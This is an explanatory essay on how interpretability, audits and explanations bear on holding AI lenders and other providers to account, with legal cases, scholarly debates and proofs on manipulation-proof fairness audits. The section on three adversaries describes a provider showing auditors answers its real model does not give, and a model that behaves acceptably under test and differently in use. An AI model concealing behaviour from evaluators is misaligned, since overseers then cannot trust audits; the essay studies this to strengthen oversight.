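# Interpretability and accountability of AI systems under adversarial vulnerability

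## What it means to hold an AI system's makers to account

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Interpretability matters to accountability when an organisation makes decisions with a model that its own staff may not understand, and then has to defend them to someone else. The defence is harder to trust when the model is easy to fool, or when the organisation does not want an inspector to see how the model behaves.

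### A refused loan

When a lender refuses a loan because a model scored the application and credit file below the lender's cut-off, the applicant wants to know why, whether the data about her were right, and what would have to change for her to be approved. A regulator is less interested in one refusal than in whether, across many applications, the model turns down one group more often than another and the lender's notices give the real reasons. A court needs evidence it can test to establish what the model did with this applicant's record, whether the lender's account of that is true, and which company is responsible for a mistake if the lender bought the score from someone else.

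American law only partly meets the applicant's need. A lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires that they accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. The commentary also gives the lender some choice in how to pick the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and name the factors on which she fell furthest short.

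Those two methods can give different results. Suppose a scorecard gives her 10 points for length of residence and 20 for existing debt. If people just above the pass mark average 18 points for residence and 25 for debt, she is 8 points short on residence and 5 on debt, so the lender lists residence first in the notice. If all applicants average 20 and 34, she is 10 points short on residence and 14 on debt, so debt comes first. The commentary allows either method. Both work only because a scorecard gives each factor its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the values of the others, so the lender has no separate points to compare and needs another way to decide what the reasons were.

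The CFPB took the view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that using a complex model excused nobody from this duty to give reasons. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, a notice that cited "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, but this did not repeal the duty. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

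A regulator looking for patterns can start with the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive a favourable decision. If a lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. The regulator can use this figure to decide where to investigate, but cannot tell from it alone whether the lender did anything wrong, since the groups may differ in income or debt. Whether a regulator investigates depends on the law it enforces. The CFPB has stopped using this kind of statistical analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), dated the change to 21 July 2026 and thought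 it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

State authorities have taken a different approach. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). In the settlement document, the office alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate and non-specific refusal notices, and that its model's use of the cohort default rate (the rate at which a college's former students default on their loans) led to disparate outcomes. Because Earnest settled, these remain allegations.

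A dispute in Vienna shows most clearly what a court needs. A mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that implied very good credit standing. The Viennese court saw clear indications that this information was wrong, though it made no finding that anyone had meant to mislead her. Its expert listed what the company would have to hand over: the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

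In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave a customer the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because she could not use either. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the protected material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much of it she may see. The judgment therefore distinguishes an explanation the customer can follow from evidence an official can check, and a provider could supply either without the other.

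### Actor, forum and consequences

The standard vocabulary for these relations comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials answered to anyone. He found the word "accountability" too loose, "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

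Holding the lender to account for the refused loan involves four steps. The lender gives the applicant its reasons. The applicant or a regulator questions those reasons and asks for records. Someone with the standing to do so judges the lender's conduct. Finally, the lender may face a fine, an order to decide again, or bad publicity. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include this last step. Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from supplying information voluntarily. Whoever judges the conduct need not impose the sanction, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get redress.

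Transparency, the disclosure of information about a system, its making or its use, provides only the first step of accountability. A lender that describes its model on a website has informed the public, but no particular body has to read the description, question it or act on it. Bovens treats openness as an important precondition for accountability, but not as accountability itself. The precondition matters because a forum that receives false or unreadable information will question and judge badly at the later steps.

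Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, applied the definition to machine learning as four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The first is the hardest to answer, because one company may assemble the data, another train a general model, a third adapt it and a fourth use it to refuse people. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this diffusion of responsibility among the barriers to accountability in 1996. Cooper and colleagues also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts responsibility from people to a tool that cannot bear blame. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, a 2024 overview, lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users among the possible actors. Here, "provider" means the organisation that builds or runs the system and answers for it. The organisation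 running the system is sometimes a public body, such as the agencies Busuioc (2020) examines in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, which use algorithms in policing, bail and sentencing.

### Why people cannot find out

A system is opaque when people who need to know how it reaches its outputs cannot find out. In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when it is open. The third is the complexity of the model, which can prevent even specialists with full access from understanding how it works.

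In the Vienna dispute, Dun & Bradstreet pleaded a trade secret, and the Court of Justice rejected the bare formula as an explanation because a lay person could not understand it. A specialist who had the formula could apparently have followed the calculation. A large neural network, however, computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, none of which corresponds in any obvious way to a reason. The engineers who trained it can have access to every weight and still be unable to tell why it refused one applicant and accepted the next.

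Interpretability can reduce this last source of opacity. It also helps somewhat with lack of expertise, since a lay reader can understand a short list of rules more easily than a network, although a court can also hire an expert, as the one in Vienna did. It does nothing about secrecy, because a provider can withhold even a ten-line scorecard unless a legal duty or commercial pressure makes it disclose it.

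There are two ways to make a model's workings understandable to a forum. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, like the scorecard above. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has given its output. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the output. It might attribute a 14-point drop in an applicant's score to existing debt and a 10-point drop to length of residence. These figures look just like the scorecard's points, but they come from a second calculation that can misrepresent how the model reached its score, whereas the scorecard's points are the model's own calculation.

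Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the output. The American rule that a lender's reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored" in effect requires faithfulness, but an applicant who reads the notice cannot check whether the lender has complied.

### What an auditor may see

An auditor might check on her behalf. An audit is a systematic check of a system against set criteria by someone other than its builders, and its reach depends on what the provider lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels of access. Applied to a lending model, the main ones come to this:

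| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail; measure the demographic parity gap |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity | Search efficiently for applications that the model mishandles; study which internal processes lead to a refusal |
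| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Look for bias in past lending records; read what the lender's own tests found |

Grey-box access covers various grades of partial access between black-box and white-box. The levels of access are not strictly ordered, since an auditor with the weights may never have seen the training data, and one with extensive documentation may be unable to run the model. Definitions also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access. The first paper argues for black-box access as the minimum auditors need, while the second argues for more.

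### Three adversaries

So far the lender's model has handled only ordinary applications, and everyone has answered honestly. Adversarial vulnerability is a system's tendency to fail when someone or something tries to make it fail. Its opposite is robustness, which Cooper and colleagues describe as whether a model behaves as expected under likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial conditions. The evidence on accountability involves three adversaries, and a safeguard against one may be useless against another.

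The most familiar adversary is an outsider who attacks the inputs, usually with an adversarial example, which is an input slightly and deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. In lending, this might be an application with small changes that raise the score above the cut-off without changing the applicant's finances. An audit on ordinary applications can miss this weakness, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding such failures. After a successful attack, the lender is a victim but may also have to answer for using a model that was so easy to fool.

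A provider can also be the adversary if an honest audit could cost it money or a licence. An auditor with black-box access sees only the answers the provider returns, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that these may differ from the real model's answers. A pass is then evidence about the returned answers, not the model customers use. The Vienna case shows that an account can differ from the practice it describes even when no one has proved intent, so an auditor has reason to check for a mismatch whatever the provider's motives.

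The remaining adversary is a model that itself conceals a behaviour, producing acceptable outputs under test and different ones in use, although nobody at the provider arranged this. "Conceals" here describes the auditor's difficulty and does not assume that the model has a motive. The concern is mainly with large models, above all language models, which, unlike a scorecard, can respond to signs that a test is under way. The provider may know as little about the behaviour as the auditor does, and this changes the remedy. An auditor facing a dishonest provider needs evidence that the provider cannot control, but when the model is the source of the concealment, the provider may be the auditor's best ally, because it has the weights, the training records and its own reasons to find the fault.

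### What the evidence has to settle

An unreadable model may not prevent a forum from holding its provider to account. Courts judge people without being able to read their brains, and outside tests might serve for models as well. It is unclear how much of what an audit or explanation establishes still holds when one of these adversaries is at work. A more practical question is whether disclosure rules, explanations and readable models have changed what providers do or what forums decide.

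No single kind of evidence can answer all of this. A proof about audits holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but a real lender may not meet them. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. The organisers can score the result exactly, but the searchers usually know that there is a fault to find, and a regulator does not. Experiments can measure overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, but they often use volunteers who lose nothing by making a mistake. Court records concern real losses, but only in disputes that someone had the knowledge and money to bring. Pooling these results would hide their differences. A method that finds planted faults in a laboratory may still not help an applicant whose lender has no duty to let anyone use it.

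## Arguments over whether opacity blocks accountability

The case for thinking that opacity blocks accountability needs only three premises:

1. A forum can hold a provider to account for a decision only by questioning the reasons for it.
2. When a model produced the decision, the reasons lie in how the model turned that input into that output.
3. If the model is opaque, nobody can find out how it did so.

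It follows that nobody can hold the provider to account for the decision. Busuioc supports the first premise, arguing that accountability differs from merely receiving information because it includes the chance to probe the logic of a decision.

Critics of the conclusion must reject at least one of the argument's premises. The philosopher Alex John London rejects the first because he thinks a good record of results can justify a decision that no one can explain. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the second because he looks for the reasons in the decisions people made when they built and adopted the system. Defenders of post-hoc explanation reject the third. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is closer to accepting the whole argument, and concludes that high-stakes decisions should not rest on opaque models when interpretable ones would perform as well.

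### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that providers should use models people can read from the start, because post-hoc explanations cannot reliably supply the reasons missing from a black box. She describes a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it would be the same as the original model, and the provider could use it and discard the black box. An imperfect imitation misdescribes some decisions. If it matches the model 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets a false explanation, and no applicant can tell whether hers is accurate.

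Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and never uses race. Age and criminal record both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to imitate the first could use race and still reproduce many of its predictions. A defendant who read the second model as an explanation would think he had been rated a higher risk because he was black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. If Rudin is right, an unfaithful explanation can lead a forum to blame a provider for the wrong thing, as well as to excuse it.

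Rudin's argument is weak where it assumes that an explanation has to imitate the whole model. The statement "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" is about one applicant, and anyone who can run the model can check it exactly. Rudin objects to such statements because the smallest sufficient change differs from person to person, and because the database may leave out some of an applicant's circumstances. Neither objection makes the statement false. Her argument is therefore strong against imitation models but much weaker against narrow claims like this one.

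*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve a clinician's working understanding of a system, make the clinician and system more accurate together, and help the clinician justify a decision. That may be true in a clinic, where the doctor can compare the explanation with the patient, but a borrower who is refused a loan has only the lender's notice and nothing to compare it with.

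Readable models also let a forum notice ordinary mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, and Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes decided bail. Rudin also suspects many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which they are supposed to weigh separately. A defence lawyer could spot either problem in a short list of rules. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks, from its documentation, that people could read it if the company published it. A simpler replacement would therefore help defendants only if the court could see it.

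### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin's proposal has little downside if readable models predict as well as opaque ones, and she calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth. Her best-known example, a model with three rules, predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

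The algorithm that found this list searches for the rules that minimise

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of each extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a ten-rule list beats a three-rule list only if its error rate is more than seven percentage points lower. A person has to choose λ, so a forum can ask someone to defend how much accuracy the provider was willing to give up for simplicity.

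A readable model that matches COMPAS might only show that COMPAS is poor, but Rudin also cites comparisons in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as readable models did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted default just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize. She helped develop both that model and the rule-list algorithm, so some of her best evidence comes from people with unusual skill at building readable models, and an ordinary lender might not do as well.

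Rudin's more general argument concerns the Rashomon set, which is all the models that perform about equally well on a task but differ in individual decisions. When data are limited, this set is often large and varied, and a large set probably contains at least one simple model. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, but does not claim to have proved that they exist. The argument also matters for accountability because, if several models are equally accurate, a lender cannot justify its choice by accuracy alone. It owes an explanation of why it picked a model that refused an applicant whom another would have approved.

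Other writers agree with Rudin about tabular data but disagree with her about other cases. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites four empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* agrees with Rudin about lending data, though it relies partly on her work. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems are too complex for any model simple enough to read. For images, Rudin describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with learned examples. It is roughly as accurate as the black box it came from, but such networks are harder to train and far longer than a rule list. None of her examples is a language model. The evidence therefore favours Rudin in the case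 of a lender with a table of incomes and debts, and that lender should have to show why it needs an opaque model.

Rudin proposes two possible rules for black-box models. The stricter one would ban them from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban depends on someone having built the alternative, and a company that profits from a secret model has little reason to look for one. The reporting rule would at least require companies to try interpretable methods, although a half-hearted attempt would make the black box look necessary. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage such attempts, which assumes that critics can get the data and test interpretable methods themselves.

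### Results instead of reasons

London argued in 2019 that patients most need a diagnosis to be correct. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, as they did with aspirin, and plausible explanations have seriously misled them. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials refuted the theory. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can interpret it will miss disease that the more accurate model would have caught. London concludes that hospitals should test a system thoroughly for a specific task, use it only for that task, and not insist on an explanation.

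According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan adds that a regulator can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without examining how the model works. The demographic parity gap makes this kind of comparison.

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and tries to show that London's conclusion still does not follow. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the decision using the model's output, and people use outputs badly, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. In another, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate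 one, apparently because they tried less hard.

Most of this is consistent with London's view, since he wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure patient outcomes. The results of such trials would also reflect doctors' mistakes in using the system. The experiments are evidence against judging a system by its model's accuracy alone, which is a narrower standard than judging it by patient outcomes.

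Buijsman's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a procedure improves over time because people can challenge decisions they think are wrong, and those responsible can find the cause and fix it. Someone who accepts every fact about herself that the decision-maker used may still dispute the reasoning, but to do so she needs to know what it was. Even if a trial shows that a system is right for 94 patients in 100, a patient cannot learn from that result whether the system is wrong in her case.

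It is less certain that explanations would give her what she needs. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation have brought little or no improvement in experiments, and he thinks this is because they don't give people any real understanding of the model. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test if every explanation that fails can be dismissed as not a real explanation. He also admits that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based case against it.

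His practical proposal avoids the dispute by keeping the opaque model out of the contested decision. He describes a health insurer whose system pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without its help. A person therefore makes every refusal and can give reasons for it. A lender could do the same with loans. However, the model would still determine who has to wait for human review, and nobody could explain that choice to the people waiting. Employees might also come to view every file they receive with suspicion because the model had not approved it.

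A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### What people can examine when they cannot read the model

Kroll thinks people often use inscrutability as an excuse. People choose what a system predicts, which data it learns from, how to test it and when it is good enough to use. Outsiders can examine those choices, and the records and procedures behind them, even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. Accountability concerns people's conduct, so an opaque model does not excuse its provider. A lender that cannot explain why it judged its model fit for rejecting applicants has failed to account for its own conduct, whatever kind of model it bought.

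This reasoning works well against a lender that cites complexity to avoid further questions. Buijsman describes similar proposals, which would have providers disclose a system's goals, how they turned those goals into technical specifications, and how well the system meets them. He notes that this information lets people object to the system as a whole, but it doesn't show an individual who thinks she was refused by mistake how the model reached its decision.

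Kroll's approach also depends on someone keeping records. Cooper and colleagues point to choices that developers hardly notice making, such as the order of a model's training examples. Changing only that order can make a surprising difference to how well a model detects tumours. If the developers treat the difference as chance and write nothing down, a later investigator has no record of the choice to examine. When the provider is the adversary, it also writes the documents that the investigator reads, so outside-the-box access helps only if she can check them against other evidence.

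### Seeing a system without power over it

Transparency can be ineffective when citizens have no way to sanction the officials responsible, a point Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made in 2018 and Pamuk restates in *Beyond Transparency*. Even if the lender published everything, including the model, a refused applicant might find a real error and still fail to get it corrected because no court, regulator or newspaper took it up.

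Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that transparency can even create new unaccountable power, because only experts can use what the government discloses. Her example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which staff had reduced because they distrusted the predictions, and another critic found that the tool discriminated against the poor. The experts never resolved their disagreement, and Pamuk complains that officials did not defend their choices in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

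Pamuk is also wary of telling individuals what to change, which the Court of Justice of the European Union thought might be enough for the customer in the Vienna case. Her example is the American policy, announced in 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and then revoking their visas. An official could tell a student which phrases to delete, and this might work, but it would also give the state more control over what students say and leave open whether the policy was justified.

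Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system in public, explaining why they chose its target, how well it meets that target, and who gains and loses by it. They would have to appeal to values that citizens can dispute. She cites the British government's handling of school-leaving grades after exams were cancelled during the pandemic. A formula based on each school's past results and its ranking of pupils gave almost 40 per cent of students lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Officials said they had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve the usual distribution. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned. Pamuk thinks the formula broke no law, so a purely legal review would have passed it.

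The example is less helpful for opaque systems than it looks. Pamuk notes that the formula was not machine learning. People could trace the injustice to particular choices in it. The grades also reached a whole year group at once, so students could easily see that others had suffered the same injustice. Refused borrowers hear separately and have no reason to compare decisions. Her argument also doesn't carry over easily to private lenders, because it concerns a system that the government set up in citizens' name. But it does identify a gap in individual explanations, since each refused applicant could have an accurate reason without anyone having to defend the pattern of refusals.

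### Explanations between opponents

Most of these arguments assume that the provider would explain honestly if it could. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption and separates cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. The refused loan is adversarial because the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision and the bank wants there to be none. Most legal demands for explanations arise in adversarial settings.

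Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and that different standard methods give different but defensible reasons. The bank picks the method, its settings and the model itself, so it can choose the explanation that suits it without saying anything false, and a judge has no correct explanation to compare it with. An official examiner would need to query the system to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the decisions. In their view, an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly.

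Their reasoning holds for an examiner with that access, but the applicant has none. A statement that the bank chose in its own interest can still be useful to her because it puts the bank on record. If the statement doesn't match the facts, a court can have reason to ask for more, as in Vienna. An explanation can therefore serve like a witness's testimony, which the other side can test and need not believe. This works only if a court or other forum later obtains better evidence.

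A regulator could also prescribe one method for everyone instead of letting the bank choose. But Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely reasonable settings, and the bank would still choose the model. Readable models only reduce the problem. An American lender can still get different main reasons from one scorecard by changing the comparison group, but a court can at least look at the points and see what the lender did. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research on such models in an adversarial setting.

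### When failure is nobody's fault

A provider may also accept that it owes an answer but deny that anyone did wrong. Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper and colleagues revised for machine learning. One is the problem of many hands, the spread of responsibility across several companies. Another is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a part in the harm but intended nothing. A third is ownership without liability, as when companies invoke trade secrecy to keep auditors out and disclaim responsibility for harm in their terms of service.

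The remaining barrier is "bugs", and it bears most directly on systems that are easy to fool. As an excuse, it goes like this:

1. Someone is to blame for a harm only if they caused it by doing something faulty.
2. Every system of this kind makes some errors, however careful its makers are.
3. Nobody is at fault for what nobody could have avoided.
4. So when the system errs, nobody is to blame.

Cooper and colleagues think this excuse was easier to see through when programs consisted of hand-written rules. Statistical models make some errors that no amount of care would remove, and a model with perfect accuracy on its training data is usually suspect. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If it misses a tumour, the developers can say they always expected some misses. If it performs much worse than 94 per cent, they can call that a bug.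 A provider can switch between these two answers as each one fails, and so never admit a fault.

The excuse depends on the mistaken inference that, because some errors are unavoidable, this one was too. The developers may not have been able to prevent every miss, but they decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and someone at the hospital decided whether a doctor would review the cases the system cleared. Those decisions could be faulty even if the error rate is exactly as promised.

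Adversarial attacks weaken the excuse further. An accuracy of 94 per cent on a test predicts future performance only if future inputs resemble those in the test, and an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails. Someone who finds a reliable way to get bad loan applications approved can use it every time, and the failure rate on those applications may approach 100 per cent. The provider's ordinary error rate does not measure how the model performs under attack, so citing it is not an adequate response to a successful one.

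A provider may say that all models of this type can be fooled. If that is true, it is still a reason to ask why the provider used one where people had something to gain by fooling it, and what safeguards it added. Opacity makes it harder to rebut the claim that nothing could have prevented the failure. When a system has readable rules, an investigator can often find the one that failed and ask whether a competent developer would have caught it. With an opaque model, she may be unable to tell whether the weakness was avoidable.

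Cooper and colleagues also note that a bug once considered inevitable can become negligence as tools and professional norms improve. Their precedent is unfair discrimination, which researchers could have dismissed as a property of the data but instead came to expect developers to correct. They want the same expectation to apply to robustness. If developers have to say in advance how a model should behave when someone tampers with its inputs, a forum has a standard for judging the model's behavior.

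Cooper and colleagues also favour strict liability for a range of harms, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it whether or not anyone proves fault. The victim would not have to show that the failure was avoidable, so the excuse would no longer work as a defence in court. But a provider could treat damages as a running cost and explain nothing, and they themselves distinguish compensating a victim from answering for what happened. Strict liability might also drive useful systems off the market, which London would count as a harm to the patients who went without them.

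### What argument cannot settle

Some of these disagreements are about values. No experiment can decide whether a patient is owed a reason as well as a good result, or whether a borrower's right to contest the refusal of her loan is worth a small loss of accuracy across all borrowers. Others depend on facts that the writers mostly assume. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to test decisions directly, but leave open how much such tests can establish. Buijsman's argument requires explanations that help people catch mistakes, but is supported by only a few experiments in which they did. Kroll and Pamuk both rely on forums to use what they learn, but a provider's records or a minister's speech cannot guarantee that they will. The excuse that AI systems are inevitably fragile depends on a claim about engineering. If developers can make a model much harder to fool at a reasonable cost, a provider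 that did not try can be held responsible for that choice.

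## Proofs about what an audit can establish

An auditor who ignores a lender's explanations and tests its decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues advise, has a fairly simple statistical task. Suppose the people who might apply for a loan fall into two groups of 5,000. The auditor picks 500 people at random from each group, submits their details to the model and counts the approvals. If the model approves about half of each group, her estimate of the demographic parity gap will usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true figure.

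But the lender could replace its model the next day, or could have given her answers that real customers would not get. Computer scientists have studied both cases mathematically, and their results are much worse for the auditor than her 6-point margin.

### Answers the lender must stand by

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) considered a lender that changes its model after the audit. They assumed that the auditor knows what kind of model the lender uses, such as a linear formula or a decision tree, but not the specific model. She submits applications to the model and can choose each one based on earlier answers. Afterwards, the lender can switch to any other model of the same kind, as long as it gives the same answers on the applications she submitted. If any answer changed, she could detect the switch by resubmitting them.

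Let H be the class of models the lender has declared, h the model it uses during the audit, and S the set of people the auditor asks about. The models that remain possible after the audit are those that agree with every recorded answer:

V = { h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S }.

Yan and Zhang call V the version space. Each model in V has a parity gap, the approval rate of one group minus that of the other, which can range from −1 to 1. The diameter of V is the largest of these gaps minus the smallest. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the auditor's estimate is within ε of the gap of every model in V, so that the estimate holds whichever of these models the lender adopts.

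An accurate audit can fail this test badly. Yan and Zhang imagine a model that refuses everyone in one group, so the gap between the groups depends only on its decisions about the other group. The auditor queries a random half of that other group and gets a good estimate of the gap. If the model class is flexible enough, the lender can still decide the remaining half however it likes, which can move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

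Knowing the class can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. For some linear models with d inputs and an allowed error of ε, an auditor who chooses her queries well needs roughly d × log(1/ε) of them to identify the model, while random sampling needs roughly 1/ε² just to estimate the gap. With ten inputs and an error of one percentage point, and ignoring constants, that is fewer than 50 queries compared with 10,000. Yan and Zhang found the strategy that needs the fewest queries in the worst case. At each step, it picks the query that would leave the least work if the less helpful answer came back. Nobody can compute this strategy for realistic models, so they also offered an approximation.

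### Why better questions stop helping

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that the advantage of clever questions disappears when the class can fit any labelling. This means that for every way of dividing the 10,000 people into approved and refused, the class contains a model that produces exactly that division. In this case

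diameter of V = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

The auditor queried 500 of the 5,000 people in each group, a share of 0.1, so the diameter is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. If she had queried no one, it would have been 2.

To confirm the figure by counting, suppose the model approved 250 of the 500 people the auditor tested in each group, giving a measured gap of zero. The lender must keep those 1,000 decisions but can choose the other 9,000 freely. If it approves everyone else in group A and refuses everyone else in group B, the approval rates are 4,750 and 250 out of 5,000, or 95 and 5 per cent. The reverse policy gives 5 and 95 per cent. A measured gap of zero is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere from −90 to +90 points. To narrow this to 5 points either way, the auditor would have to query 95 per cent of the population.

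The formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor queried. Whom she chose and what the model answered don't matter, because in a class this flexible the decision on one person carries no information about anyone else. Randomly sampling the same number of people from each group does as well as any other strategy.

Aiming can still help an auditor who worries about a change in one direction only. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the gap could widen against the less favoured group, whatever set of people the auditor picks. Their lower bound is

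(N − B) / s,

where N is the number of people whose decisions the lender could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of queries and s is the size of the larger group. In the example, N consists of the 2,500 refused members of the favoured group and the 2,500 approved members of the other, so the bound is (5,000 − 1,000) / 5,000, or 0.8. That is a little better than the 0.9 that random sampling left. But to get there the auditor must spend every query on those 5,000 people, which means knowing the model's decisions beforehand, and she gives up protection against a change the other way. The whole interval is still 1.8 wide.

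### Capacity is not the same as opacity

In this theorem, the audit fails because of the model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary answers. Godinot and colleagues measured capacity by assigning random labels to people and checking how well the best model in a class could reproduce those labels. Scores run from 0, when the model does no better than chance, to 1, when it can match any labels. The researchers tested 500 combinations of model type and settings, using linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (large collections of small trees whose outputs are added together). The data covered 395 students, 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS and 22,268 adults from an income survey. For each combination, they simulated random audits of a tenth of the people and averaged the resulting diameters to get a figure they call manipulability.

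Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. For the most flexible models, it was close to the maximum of 2 on the student and income data but much lower on the COMPAS data, where no model class had a capacity above 0.2. Linear models were easy to audit on the larger datasets but harder on the student data, which covers only 395 people, because even a simple formula can fit a good share of such a small population.

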